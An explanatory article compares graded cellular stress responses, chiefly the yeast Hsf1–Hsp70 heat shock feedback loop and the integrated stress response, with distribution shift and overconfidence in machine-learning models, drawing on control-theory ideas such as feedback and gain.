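# Graded stress responses in cells as models for AI systems under distribution shift

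## What are a cell's stress response and an AI system's distribution shift?

A cellular stress response is the set of changes a cell makes when heat, poison, infection or another harsh condition damages its molecules. The cell produces more of the molecules that repair damage, delays growth, and returns to normal once the repairs have worked. If they fail, it may go dormant or die. In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. The model usually makes more mistakes as a result, but its output looks much as it did before.

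Biologists study stress responses and machine-learning researchers study distribution shift, mostly without reference to each other, but both involve the same engineering problem. A system that works well under one set of conditions needs to detect when those conditions change, respond roughly in proportion to the problem, and stop responding afterwards. Cells do this routinely. AI systems have some of the necessary parts, but it is an open question whether the way cells combine such parts can guide the design of AI systems.

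### Protein folding and what threatens it

A protein starts out as a chain of amino acids, small molecules that the cell links in an order set by a gene. To work, the chain has to fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. An enzyme, for example, needs the right shape to bind the molecule it works on. The review *Chaperones* explains that some chains fold without help and others cannot.

A protein keeps its folded shape mostly through weak attractions, with the oily stretches of its chain tucked inside, away from water. Heat makes the chain jostle harder until those attractions break. *Heat shock proteins in protein folding and reactivation* (Malkeyeva, Kiseleva and Fedorova, 2025) lists altered acidity as another cause of unfolding. Many poisons disrupt the fold chemically. Heavy metals, for instance, react with sulphur-containing groups on the chain and bend it out of shape. Unfolding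 often does more harm than the loss of one enzyme's function, because the exposed oily stretches stick to each other and the proteins clump into aggregates that can themselves be toxic. The same kind of clumping makes egg white set when it is boiled.

Proteotoxic stress is any condition that makes a cell's proteins lose their working shape faster than the cell can repair or remove them. The definition therefore sets no particular temperature at which stress begins.

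Chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold or refold, do much of the repair. Some, called "holdases", only hold on to a damaged chain so that it cannot clump. *Catalyzing Protein Folding by Chaperones* contrasts these with "foldases", which use ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, to actively promote folding. The main chaperone here, Hsp70, uses ATP. It stretches a misfolded chain open, giving it another chance to fold properly, and according to *Hsp70 diversification and repurposing across the tree of life* it can also undo clumps that have already formed. Chains that cannot be repaired go to the cell's disposal machinery.

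Chaperones are proteins, so a cell that needs more of them has to switch on their genes. A protein called a transcription factor activates a gene by binding the DNA beside it. The cell then copies the gene into messenger RNA, and ribosomes build the protein from that copy. For chaperone genes in yeast and animals, the transcription factor is Hsf1, which Hsp70 holds inactive until damaged proteins draw the Hsp70 away. *Heat Shock Response and Heat Shock Proteins* reports that chaperone levels rise quickly under stress and fall back once conditions recover.

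Biologists disagree about which changes in a cell count as a stress response. The journal *Cell Systems* put the question to a panel of them in 2022, in *What differentiates a stress response from responsiveness in general?* Gábor Balázsi drew the line at a loss of fitness. A bacterium that finds a preferred sugar is merely responsive, whereas one that makes extra chaperones after a sudden rise in temperature is reacting to something that has slowed its division. Christine Vogel described a network of stress responses with different triggers and a shared result, a healthy cell. David Des Marais, a plant biologist, doubted that the distinction holds for plants and the physical conditions around them, because many plants adjust to water shortage under the midday sun every day of the growing season.

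On the panel, Amy Schmid discussed microbes that live in water ten times as salty as the sea. Moderate conditions kill them, because they burst if the water gets too fresh. Whether a condition is stressful depends on what the organism's machinery is suited to. Similarly, whether data counts as shifted depends on the data the model was trained on.

### Three ways for data to shift

A trained model is a function that engineers have fitted to examples. Write *x* for an input, say a photograph, and *y* for the right answer. The training examples come from some joint distribution, which factors into two pieces:

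$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

Here p(x) describes which inputs occur and how often, and p(y|x) describes which answer is right for a given input. Standard practice assumes that both stay the same between training and use, but they can change in different ways.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast differ from those in the training images. The paper also lists more mundane causes, including a camera that has started to blur and a software module written for Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

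Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data, where its probability p(y) was zero. For example, a sign detector built for European roads might be given an image of a Chinese traffic sign. If the detector can output only labels from its list of European signs, any label it outputs will be wrong.

Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a commercial model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fever had been decent evidence of bacterial sepsis, but it became much weaker evidence when Covid-19 arrived, because so many feverish patients had a virus. The hospital switched the model off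 in April 2020.

Real cases rarely fit one category cleanly, and the sepsis model is an example. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the rise may have been the model correctly flagging sicker patients, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and the alert count alone is not enough to distinguish covariate shift from concept drift.

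The terminology is also inconsistent. Hodge and colleagues classify concept shift under semantic shift, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes. Concept shift should be kept separate from the arrival of new classes because the two are detected differently. Inputs from a new class may look unusual, but pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, so no monitor that examines only the inputs can detect it, and someone has to check the system's answers.

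*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. If the training data contained nothing like a given *x*, they don't determine p(y|x) there, so it means little to ask whether that value has changed.

For large models, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *OODBench* that vision-language models, which take images and text together, learn from collections so vast and loosely labelled that nobody can list the categories in them. Most developers also do not publish their training data. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for common objects in uncommon circumstances, such as in an odd form or in a scene they have little to do with. They gave ten leading models about 40,000 yes-or-no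 questions on these images, and the models did markedly worse than on ordinary images.

### Confidently wrong

Shift would matter less if models reliably became hesitant when it happened. A toy calculation shows why they may not. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by body weight alone. From a weight of *w* kilograms it computes a score *s* and then a probability that the animal is a dog:

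$$s = \frac{w-8}{2}, \qquad p(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

An animal weighing 10 kilograms scores 1 and is classified as a dog with 73% probability, a sensible level of uncertainty near the border. A 60-kilogram sheep scores 26 and is classified as a dog with a probability only about five parts in a trillion short of certainty.

Two features of the formula produce this. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" must add up to 1, so the formula can't assign any probability to "neither". The score also keeps growing with distance from the cat-dog border, even in regions with no training data. The apparent confidence therefore measures how far the input lies from the border between known classes. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to estimate a separate quantity, the input's distance from anything known.

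Large models make similar errors. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which five models counted the legs of animals in doctored pictures, where birds had three legs and mammals five. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the normal number for the animal. Newer models may count better. When a model answers "four" for both an ordinary dog and a five-legged one, a user who sees only the answer can't tell that anything is wrong. Asking the model for an uncertainty estimate isn't a reliable fix, because Ovadia and colleagues established in 2019 that these estimates also get worse under shift. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) takes that result as its background.

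### Thermostats

Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, uses a thermostat to introduce the terms engineers use for self-correcting systems. A thermometer is the sensor, the temperature the householder has chosen is the set point, and the difference between the set point and the actual temperature is the error. The thermostat compares the two temperatures and turns on the heating or the cooling, which Billman calls the effector and engineers call the actuator. As the heating warms the air, the error shrinks until the thermostat turns the heating off. This is negative feedback, in which a system's output reduces the signal that drives it, and it makes the response self-limiting.

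A household thermostat usually has two states, on and off. A graded response needs one more idea, gain, which is the amount of correction per unit of error. Boyd, in *Feedback control systems*, works through an example with a heated plate. The plate should sit at 150°F in a room at 70°F, and each watt of heating raises it by one degree, so the heater runs at 80 watts. Now 5 watts of stray heat arrive. With no sensor, the plate ends up 5 degrees too hot. With a sensor, the controller can cut the power by *k* watts for every degree of error *e*, and the plate settles where

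$$e = 5 - ke, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{5}{1+k}$$

A gain of 10 reduces the error to 0.45 degrees. The error does not reach zero because this kind of controller corrects only while some error remains. The heater runs about 4.5 watts lower while the stray heat lasts, then returns to 80 watts.

Feedback corrects disturbances to the plate but not faults in the thermometer. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the same controller holds the plate about 0.9 degrees too cold, and a higher gain brings that error closer to a full degree. This weakness matters for AI because a model's stated confidence is also a sensor, and the sheep example shows how badly it can misread.

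Billman also describes feedforward, in which the system reacts to a disturbance before the controlled quantity changes. For example, the furnace starts when someone opens a window, before the room cools. A monitor that reacts to a strange input before anyone has seen a wrong answer does the same.

The term "set point" needs some care in biology. Nobody sets a target level inside a cell, and *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes fixed set points even for blood calcium and glucose, two textbook cases. For cells, a safer description is a level at which damage and repair balance.

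Engineers have long borrowed ideas from the body's self-regulation. *Stratodynamics* dates the word "homeostasis" to 1926, when the physiologist Walter Cannon coined it for the processes that keep the body's internal conditions roughly steady. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units that changed its own configuration when a disturbance upset its balance.

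### Six features for comparing cells and machines

"Cells adapt and AI should too" is too vague to be right or wrong. The comparison becomes testable when it goes feature by feature:

1. What the system senses. It may be the damage itself, or a stand-in such as a strange input.
2. How the strength of the response scales with the trouble. Christian Münch, in the *Cell Systems* panel, described cellular stress responses as fine adjustments that activate to varying degrees, rather than simple switches.
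3. Which actions are available. A cell can refold proteins, destroy them or make fewer of them.
4. How the response ends, and in particular whether success ends it or someone has to step in.
5. When the system gives up on repair. For damaged DNA, according to Alexander Löwer on the same panel, this depends on how long the damage lasts as well as on how much there is.
6. What the response costs. Laurence Yang's example is *E. coli* bacteria that evolved in the laboratory to survive extreme oxidative stress and grew less fit in its absence.

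The Michigan sepsis model scores poorly on nearly all of these. Nurses on a ward served as the sensor by complaining of too many alerts. The response wasn't graded, since the only action was to turn the alerts off, and turning them on again would take another human decision. Turning them off also meant that patients who did have bacterial sepsis no longer set off an alert.

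## How does a cell sense damaged proteins and switch the alarm off again?

A yeast cell in hot broth can detect damaged proteins, respond to them and shut the response off without outside intervention, unlike the Michigan sepsis model. It does this largely with two proteins, Hsf1 and Hsp70, and Hsp70 acts as both the repairer and the sensor. Biologists call this the heat shock response, although alcohol and some poisons can also trigger it. Much of what they know about it comes from baker's yeast, whose genes are easy to delete and replace.

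### The loop from start to finish

At 25°C, a temperature that doesn't stress the cell, Hsp70 binds loosely to Hsf1 and keeps it from activating genes. Hsp70 molecules keep falling off, but the cell has more than 500 of them for every molecule of Hsf1, so another soon binds in the same place.

When the temperature jumps, proteins unfold and expose their oily stretches. Hsp70 binds to these with the same part of its surface that it uses to hold Hsf1, so an Hsp70 molecule bound to a damaged protein can't also bind Hsf1. Drawing a molecule away from one binding partner by adding a large amount of another is called titration. When an Hsp70 now falls off Hsf1, there is often no other Hsp70 nearby to replace it, and the Hsf1 can work.

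Free Hsf1 activates the chaperone genes, including those for Hsp70. At first, damaged proteins bind the new Hsp70 as fast as ribosomes make it. Once there is more Hsp70 than the damaged proteins can bind, the surplus binds Hsf1 again and the genes become less active, so the response is self-limiting.

Hsf1 responds to a shortage of unoccupied Hsp70, which means a lack of spare repair capacity, and nothing in this loop measures temperature. A cell with plenty of spare capacity can therefore go through mild heat with little response. Ranawade, Sharma and Levine (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Modeling the Heat-Shock Response*, describe several models in which the resting level of chaperones sets the threshold. A second heat shock can likewise provoke a different response from the first, because the chaperones left over may be enough to deal with it.

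Bacteria do sense temperature directly. *E. coli* lacks Hsf1 and uses a different protein, sigma-32, to switch on its chaperone genes. The bacterial version of Hsp70 binds sigma-32 and inactivates it, so bacteria have the titration loop too. But at ordinary temperatures, the messenger RNA for sigma-32 folds back on itself and covers the spot where a ribosome would attach. Heat melts the fold, which lets ribosomes attach, and the cell makes more sigma-32 whether or not any protein has unfolded yet.

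In Billman's terms this is feedforward. On its own it would be a poor guide to damage, because it would miss a poison that unfolds proteins at normal temperature and would react to harmless warmth. Combined with the titration loop, it seems to work well. According to Ranawade and colleagues, engineers who analysed the bacterial circuit concluded that the feedforward part makes the response larger and the feedback parts bring it to the right level sooner. One feedback part is an enzyme that destroys sigma-32 when chaperones are plentiful.

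### Two equations

Ranawade and colleagues boil the titration loop down to two quantities, the concentration of free chaperone, *p*, and the concentration of free Hsf1, *f*:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha(f) + k\,(f_{tot}-f) - k^{\dagger} f p - \lambda p - \phi p$$

$$\frac{df}{dt} = k\,(f_{tot}-f) - k^{\dagger} f p$$

The total amount of Hsf1, f_tot, is fixed, so f_tot − f is the amount bound to chaperones. These pairs separate at rate *k* and form at rate *k*†. The cell makes new chaperone at rate α(f), which rises with free Hsf1. Chaperone is lost through ordinary breakdown at rate λ, and misfolded proteins take it up at rate φ. The stress enters the model only through φ.

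At a steady state both rates of change are zero. Writing *K* for the binding constant k/k†, which is the chaperone level at which half the Hsf1 is free, gives

$$f = \frac{f_{tot}}{1+p/K}, \qquad p = \frac{\alpha(f)}{\lambda+\phi}$$

Less free chaperone means more free Hsf1, and more free Hsf1 means more chaperone. The cell settles where the two conditions agree.

Some made-up numbers show how this plays out. Let production be 6*f*, and let the total Hsf1, the binding constant and the breakdown rate all equal 1. Putting one condition into the other leaves a quadratic equation:

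$$\frac{6f^2}{1+\phi} + f - 1 = 0$$

With no stress, the positive solution is f = 1/3, which makes p = 2. The table adds two levels of stress. Its last column gives the free chaperone in a cell with the loop cut, where production stays at the resting rate of 2 regardless of stress.

| Stress, φ | Free Hsf1 | Chaperone production | Free chaperone | Free chaperone with the loop cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
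| 0 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The response is graded because more stress leaves more Hsf1 free. It is also limited, because free Hsf1 cannot exceed the total of 1.

When φ jumps from 0 to 2, the cell initially makes 2 units of chaperone per unit of time and loses 6, so the amount of free chaperone falls. As it falls, more Hsf1 is released and production rises, until production and losses both equal 3. Free chaperone then stays at 1, which is more than the 0.67 in a cell without the loop but only half the resting level.

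Recovery stays partial for the same reason that the heated plate in Boyd's example never quite got back to 150°F. If free chaperone returned to 2, Hsf1 would fall to 0.33 and production to 2, far too little to cover losses of 6. Full recovery comes only after the damage stops. With φ back at zero, production of 3 exceeds losses of 1, so chaperone builds up to 2 again and free Hsf1 falls to 0.33.

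Ranawade and colleagues present the two equations as a demonstration and acknowledge their faults. With a realistic ratio of Hsf1 to chaperone, the model responds to heat more slowly than cells do. It also leaves out the delay between the copying of a gene and the appearance of the finished protein, random variation between cells, and the location of molecules within the cell, although the location of Hsp70 matters a good deal in real cells.

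Another simplification, which matters to anyone hoping to borrow the design, is that the modeller decides when the damage ends. The modeller sets φ by hand, and chaperones in these equations never repair anything. Those that bind a misfolded protein are permanently removed.

### Watching Hsp70 leave and come back

Biologists proposed the titration loop long before anyone had observed a full cycle of it. In *Dynamic control of Hsf1 during heat shock by a chaperone switch*, Zheng, Krakowiak and colleagues (2016) looked for one by pulling tagged Hsf1 out of yeast cells and identifying the proteins attached to it. In unstressed cells, only the two main forms of yeast Hsp70 were attached in all three repeats. Five minutes after a shift to 39°C, Hsp70 was absent from two of the repeats and scarce in the third. Within the hour it was attached again, although the cells were still hot.

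Hsf1 and Hsp70 also bound each other in a test tube with nothing else present. Adding a fivefold excess of Aβ42, the sticky protein fragment that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, left less Hsf1 bound to Hsp70, which is roughly what titration predicts.

Zheng and colleagues tracked Hsf1's activity over time by giving the cells a reporter gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, which Hsf1 switches on. The protein is long-lived, so the glow accumulates while Hsf1 is active and stays flat once Hsf1 stops working. The team moved cells from 25°C to 35, 39 or 43°C. The glow rose quickly and then almost levelled off, at a higher plateau for a higher temperature, but it kept rising slightly for the rest of the experiment.

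The team's six-equation model produced similar plateaus, but the researchers had chosen the amount of unfolded protein at each temperature partly to match the final glow. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the response to heat is graded and self-limiting, but weaker evidence that the model correctly explains why.

The model is still worth examining because its alarm ends differently from the one in the two-equation version. Heat produces a single batch of unfolded protein at the start. Hsp70 stays bound to this protein sixty times longer than to Hsf1, so the unfolded protein takes up Hsp70 that would otherwise bind Hsf1. Hsp70 then clears the bound protein at a rate of about one molecule in two million per minute, so practically none of the damage goes away over the two simulated hours. The alarm stops anyway because the cell has made enough Hsp70 to bind all of the unfolded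 protein and have some left over. In the two-equation model, damage keeps arriving and using up chaperone, so the alarm never fully stops until the stress does. Real cells presumably face both an initial batch of damage and continuing damage. In either case, inactive Hsf1 means that the cell has spare repair capacity, though it may not have finished the repairs.

### A false alarm

The model also yielded a prediction that nobody had built into it. If Hsf1 responds only to a shortage of free Hsp70, then anything that binds enough Hsp70 should activate Hsf1, even in an unheated cell with healthy proteins.

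Zheng and colleagues tested this with a decoy. They removed the parts of Hsf1 needed to bind DNA and put a well-folded fluorescent protein in their place, so the decoy could occupy Hsp70 but could not activate a gene. They then used a hormone to vary how much decoy yeast cells produced. The more decoy the cells made, the more active their own, intact Hsf1 became. The fluorescent protein alone had only a modest effect. The decoy also did not clump, which argues against the simpler explanation that it was just another misfolded protein.

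Le Breton and Mayer's (2016) commentary on the work, *A model for handling cell stress*, called the results the strongest evidence to that date that Hsp70 controls the response by binding Hsf1 directly. The experiment also exposes a weakness in the sensor, because Hsf1 reacts the same way to a shortage whether or not damage caused it. The plate controller had the same problem with a faulty thermometer.

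### Gain, and the price of too much

Heat also causes the cell to attach phosphate groups to Hsf1 (phosphorylation). Zheng and colleagues tested whether this switches Hsf1 on, as many biologists had thought. They found phosphate at 73 places on the protein, and altering 40 sites one at a time made no significant difference. So they replaced every building block that could carry a phosphate, 152 of them, except one that Hsf1 needs to bind DNA. The cells lived, and their Hsf1 still responded to heat at 75% of the normal strength.

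They also did the reverse, making a version of Hsf1 with 116 substitutions that imitate permanent phosphorylation. This version was seven times as active as normal Hsf1 in unstressed cells, and heat raised its activity further. Neither change affected how well Hsp70 bound to Hsf1.

Phosphorylation therefore behaves like the gain in a control system. It changes how much chaperone the cell makes for a given amount of free Hsf1, without changing the sensor. In the worked example, phosphorylation would change the 6 in the production term. Doubling it to 12 raises free chaperone from 2 to 3 at rest, and from 0.62 to 1 at the highest stress.

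The timing also helps explain why the glow kept rising slowly. Hsp70 leaves Hsf1 within five minutes, whereas phosphorylation peaks at about twenty minutes and lasts for at least two hours. In cells whose Hsf1 could not be phosphorylated, the late rise disappeared.

Cells don't run at high gain all the time, even though it would give them more chaperone, because it slows their growth. The permanently "phosphorylated" yeast grew normally at 30°C but poorly at 37°C, where the extra protection was supposed to help. Very high levels of intact Hsf1 also slowed the growth of normal cells, about twenty times as much as the decoy did.

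Some of that harm could have come from tying up Hsp70. To check, Zheng and colleagues joined the DNA-binding part of Hsf1 to a gene activator from a herpes virus. The hybrid lacks the region through which Hsf1 holds Hsp70, yet it slowed growth just as much as intact Hsf1. The harm therefore seems to come mostly from running the genetic programme when the cell doesn't need it. Extra Hsp70, which reduces Hsf1 activity, partly restored the cells' growth.

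### Cutting the loop

The decoy experiment shows that a shortage of Hsp70 turns Hsf1 on, but not that new Hsp70 turns it off. The alarm might instead die down as the damage goes away.

Krakowiak, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Hsf1 and Hsp70 constitute a two-component feedback loop*, distinguished between these possibilities by breaking the feedback loop. Yeast has four genes for the Hsp70 in its main compartment. The team deleted all four and put back two copies of one of them, controlled by a DNA switch that does not respond to Hsf1. The altered cells had about the usual amount of Hsp70 at rest, or slightly more, but could not make extra in response to heat.

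At 39°C, Hsf1 switched on as fast in the altered cells as in normal ones, but then it stayed on. The glow levelled off in normal cells, while in the altered cells it kept rising for as long as the heat lasted.

That could have meant that the altered cells were worse off. To find out, Krakowiak and colleagues attached a red fluorescent label to Hsp104, a protein that gathers on aggregates and helps to break them up. Red spots appeared in both kinds of cell soon after the heat shock and dissolved at the same rate. The altered cells also grew as well as normal ones at 30°C and only slightly worse at 37°C. So the cells needed the extra Hsp70 to end the alarm, but in this experiment the Hsp70 they already had before the heat shock was enough to clear the aggregates.

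This is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone thinking about artificial versions of the loop, because it shows that a system can finish its visible repairs and still behave as if there were an emergency if nothing restores the quantity its sensor measures.

This result needs careful interpretation because only Hsp70 had lost its link to Hsf1. The other genes that Hsf1 controls could still respond, and some of them may have helped with the clean-up. The result is also puzzling because, if the aggregates had gone, the resting stock of Hsp70 should have been free to return to Hsf1. One plausible explanation is that the heat was still unfolding proteins that never formed visible aggregates, and that these kept the Hsp70 occupied. Krakowiak and colleagues acknowledge that Hsp104 may not recognise every kind of unfolded protein.

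The altered and normal cells took longer to diverge than the 2016 version of the model had predicted, so the team cut the model's maximum rate of Hsp70 production to a fifth of its earlier value. The revised model matched the results from both kinds of cell.

The same work explains why Hsp70 has to bind Hsf1 loosely. The team deleted short pieces of Hsf1 one after another to find the segment that Hsp70 binds. They measured the binding strength at 9 micromolar, which is weak for two proteins that work together. Hsp70 so heavily outnumbers Hsf1 that tight binding would keep Hsf1 inactive even when most of the Hsp70 was occupied elsewhere. Yeast without the segment had overactive Hsf1 at rest and were slow to shut it down after heat, while yeast with three copies of the segment shut it down faster than normal. The binding strength therefore sets both how readily the alarm starts and how quickly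 it stops.

### Getting Hsp70 back to the nucleus

Hsf1 works in the nucleus, where the DNA is, but much of the damage is outside the nucleus. New Hsp70 that stays stuck to damaged proteins there does not help switch Hsf1 off.

Garde, Dea and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback control of the heat shock response by spatiotemporal regulation of Hsp70*, asked which of the 42 genes that Hsf1 controls in yeast help to turn it off. For 39 of these genes, one at a time, they managed to delete the short stretch of DNA where Hsf1 binds, so that heat could no longer raise the gene's output by the usual route. Most of the deletions made little difference to how long Hsf1 stayed active. Five left Hsf1 more active than normal after four hours of heat, but no deletion came near the effect of cutting off Hsp70 altogether.

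The clearest case was Fes1, a protein that makes Hsp70 release the proteins bound to it. In cells that could not make extra Fes1, Hsp70 lingered in clumps outside the nucleus, and less of it was in the nucleus after an hour of heat. The team reproduced the behaviour of this strain, and of three of the others, by changing only the rate at which Hsp70 releases damaged proteins in the model. They concluded that a main loop controls how much Hsp70 the cell has, and an auxiliary loop controls how soon that Hsp70 is freed and returns to the nucleus.

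The auxiliary loop depends on the type of stress. When Garde and colleagues repeated the screen with 8.5% alcohol instead of heat, the five genes no longer mattered and four different ones did. All four have some connection to mitochondria, the compartments where yeast burns alcohol for energy. Hsp70 was central in both screens. So the cell uses a shortage of free Hsp70 as a general measure of stress, with different helpers to deal with whatever is using up the Hsp70.

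Hsp70 also has partners that direct it to its targets, and one of these, Apj1, seems to matter for shut-off. Garde and colleagues found that cells do not need to make more Apj1 during heat, but that cells without any kept Hsf1 far too active. *Nuclear and cytosolic J-domain proteins provide synergistic control of Hsf1* (2025) offers a likely reason. Late in the response, Apj1 directs Hsp70 to the Hsf1 molecules still on the DNA, and they come off. If this is right, shut-off depends on this targeting as well as on spare Hsp70 returning to Hsf1.

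### Does heat also reach Hsf1 directly?

Recent work has complicated both claims made so far, that Hsf1 responds only to the supply of free Hsp70 and that unfolded proteins are the usual cause of a shortage.

Omkar, Kline and colleagues (2025) object in *Mechanosensor-mediated Hsp70 phosphorylation orchestrates the landscape of the heat shock response* that Hsf1 turns on too soon after a temperature jump for unfolded proteins to have tied up enough Hsp70. They propose a faster route, in which heat stretches the cell's outer membrane, a sensor protein there detects the stretch, and an enzyme then attaches a phosphate to Hsp70 near the site where it grips other proteins. They detected this phosphate within a minute. A drug that stretches the membrane caused the same change to Hsp70 without heat, but a chemical that makes proteins misfold did not, even after four hours.

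The team then made yeast whose only Hsp70 could not accept the phosphate. In these cells, Hsp70 mostly stayed bound to Hsf1 during heat, the chaperone genes the team measured did not respond, and the cells could not grow at 37°C. If this is right, Hsp70 releases Hsf1 partly in response to a signal unrelated to damage, and yeast has something like the bacterial thermometer after all.

This evidence is not enough to reject titration. The mutation changed how strongly Hsp70 bound to nearly half of its identified partners, so some of the mutation's effects on Hsf1 could be indirect. A little Hsp70 still detached from Hsf1 when the mutant cells were heated, and Omkar and colleagues accept that titration may explain this. A membrane signal also doesn't explain why the decoy activated Hsf1 without heat.

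Newly made proteins are also a better candidate for a fast source of unfolded protein than old ones, which heat unfolds slowly. *Cytoplasmic protein misfolding titrates Hsp70 to activate nuclear Hsf1* (2019) identifies new proteins as the ones that draw Hsp70 away. In *Chaperone condensates buffer the heat shock response against pleiotropic inputs*, Dyer, Krystosek and colleagues (2026) trace many of them to ribosomes. A ribosome contains dozens of proteins, and heat halts its assembly while the cell is still making the parts. The unused parts tend to clump, and they attract Hsp70 and Sis1, one of the proteins that direct Hsp70. When the team used a drug to block the production of new proteins, heat had a weaker effect on the chaperone genes. The drug should have made little difference if membrane stretch alone were responsible for that effect.

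Dyer and colleagues raise a different problem, concerning how graded the response is. They compared heat with arsenite, concentrated salt, a drug that blocks ribosome assembly, and a chemical that cells use in place of a protein building block. All five stresses drove Sis1 into clumps, but heat switched on the chaperone genes strongly, arsenite moderately, and the other three had no significant effect. Removing Sis1 from the nucleus raised the activity of these genes in unstressed cells and under every stress except heat.

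They interpret the chaperones in the nucleus as a buffer. Most stresses use up only part of it, so the genes stay off, but heat uses up nearly all of it and the genes turn on. They therefore describe the response as closer to a switch with a threshold than to a dial.

This conflicts with the smooth curve in the worked example, but less so with the fuller models. Zheng and colleagues assumed that three copies of Hsf1 must act together on a gene, so that doubling a small amount of free Hsf1 raises production almost eightfold. Such a rule keeps output low until the reserve is nearly gone and then raises it steeply. Past the threshold, the response can still grow with the severity of the heat, as the plateaus at 35, 39 and 43°C suggest.

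Dyer and colleagues found that the false building block strongly activated a fluorescent reporter but only modestly raised expression of the cell's own chaperone genes. A long-lived reporter accumulates over small or brief bursts of activity, so the earlier experiments, which relied on one, may have overstated weak responses. But the team measured the response to each stress at only one time point, between fifteen minutes and three hours after the stress began, and could have missed an early peak.

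It is unclear how much of this applies to animals. Mammalian Hsf1 lacks the segment that Hsp70 binds in yeast. Animal Hsf1 also has to assemble into groups of three before it can bind DNA, whereas yeast Hsf1 is always assembled this way. Le Breton and Mayer describe a rival model in which heat directly causes this assembly, and purified human Hsf1 does assemble at about the temperature of a heat shock. But Ranawade and colleagues cite experiments in which human cells with extra Hsp70 showed a four- to fivefold drop in Hsf1's ability to activate genes. Human Hsf1 therefore probably responds to both heat and the supply of chaperones, as sigma-32 does in bacteria.

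Under extreme stress, the response changes in kind as well as in size. *Cytoplasmic protein misfolding titrates Hsp70* reports that when stress made protein repair in yeast collapse, Hsf1 began to activate a wider set of genes than it does in ordinary heat. The paper calls this a hyperstress programme.

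## When does a cell stop repairing and slow down, go dormant or die?

Making more chaperones helps only if they can keep up with the damage. A cell that keeps producing proteins at full speed keeps adding new chains that may misfold. Yeast and animal cells can therefore cut overall protein production, and if that fails, animal cells can destroy themselves in an orderly process called apoptosis. This is a workable last resort in an animal because other cells can usually take over the dead cell's job. Some bacteria can instead leave behind a dormant spore.

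These steps overlap. A stressed human cell starts accumulating proteins that promote its death while it is still making repairs, so whether it survives depends largely on how fast each process develops and what limits it.

### Cutting protein production

The integrated stress response is a pathway in which four sensor enzymes, each responding to different stresses, slow protein production through one shared switch. *The integrated stress response* (Costa-Mattioli and Walter, 2020) describes what activates each enzyme in animals, whereas yeast has only one of the four, GCN2.

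| Sensor | Main trigger | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PERK | Misfolded proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum, where the cell folds proteins for export | Changes in the fluidity of the membrane around it |
| GCN2 | A shortage of amino acids | Ultraviolet light, viruses, oxidative stress |
| PKR | Double-stranded RNA from viruses | The cell's own RNA, when it folds into a similar shape |
| HRI | A shortage of haem, the iron-carrying part of haemoglobin | Heat, oxidative stress, faulty mitochondria, clumped proteins |

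All four attach a phosphate to the same spot on eIF2-alpha, one part of the protein eIF2, which brings the first amino acid to a ribosome. After each delivery, eIF2 holds a spent fuel molecule, and a second protein, eIF2B, must replace it with a fresh one before eIF2 can deliver again. eIF2 with the phosphate attached sticks to eIF2B and blocks it. The remaining eIF2 then can't get fresh fuel either, and protein production falls throughout the cell.

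A shortage of charged eIF2 reduces production of most proteins, but it increases production of ATF4, the best known of a few exceptions. ATF4 is a transcription factor that activates stress genes. Its messenger RNA begins with two short decoy sequences, and the second overlaps the start of the ATF4 sequence. In a healthy cell, a ribosome reads the first decoy, quickly picks up a charged eIF2, starts again at the second decoy and so misses ATF4. When charged eIF2 is scarce, the ribosome travels further before it can start again, so it often passes the second decoy and reads ATF4 instead.

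About half of all messenger RNAs contain decoys of this general kind, but only some of these mRNAs escape the cut in translation, and Costa-Mattioli and Walter list the reason as an open question. They also point out that ATF4 would be useless if the cell could not translate the genes that ATF4 activates. The cell must therefore keep some charged eIF2, so they compare the response to a rheostat, the device behind a dimmer switch.

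### Starting production again

During the slowdown, cells make GADD34, a protein that guides an enzyme to eIF2 to remove the phosphate. ATF4 activates the gene for GADD34, so a stronger slowdown produces more of the protein that ends it. A related protein, CReP, is always present and does the same job slowly.

CReP may play a larger part in ending the response than textbooks suggest, since they attribute it mostly to GADD34. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *How is the integrated stress response terminated?* describes work from 2026 in which Anne Bertolotti's group captured CReP from human cells together with the proteins it acts on. CReP was bound to eIF2 that was still stuck to eIF2B. The phosphate on eIF2 is out of reach in this complex unless CReP is present to let the enzyme remove it. eIF2 then moves from the site where it blocks eIF2B to the site where eIF2B recharges it.

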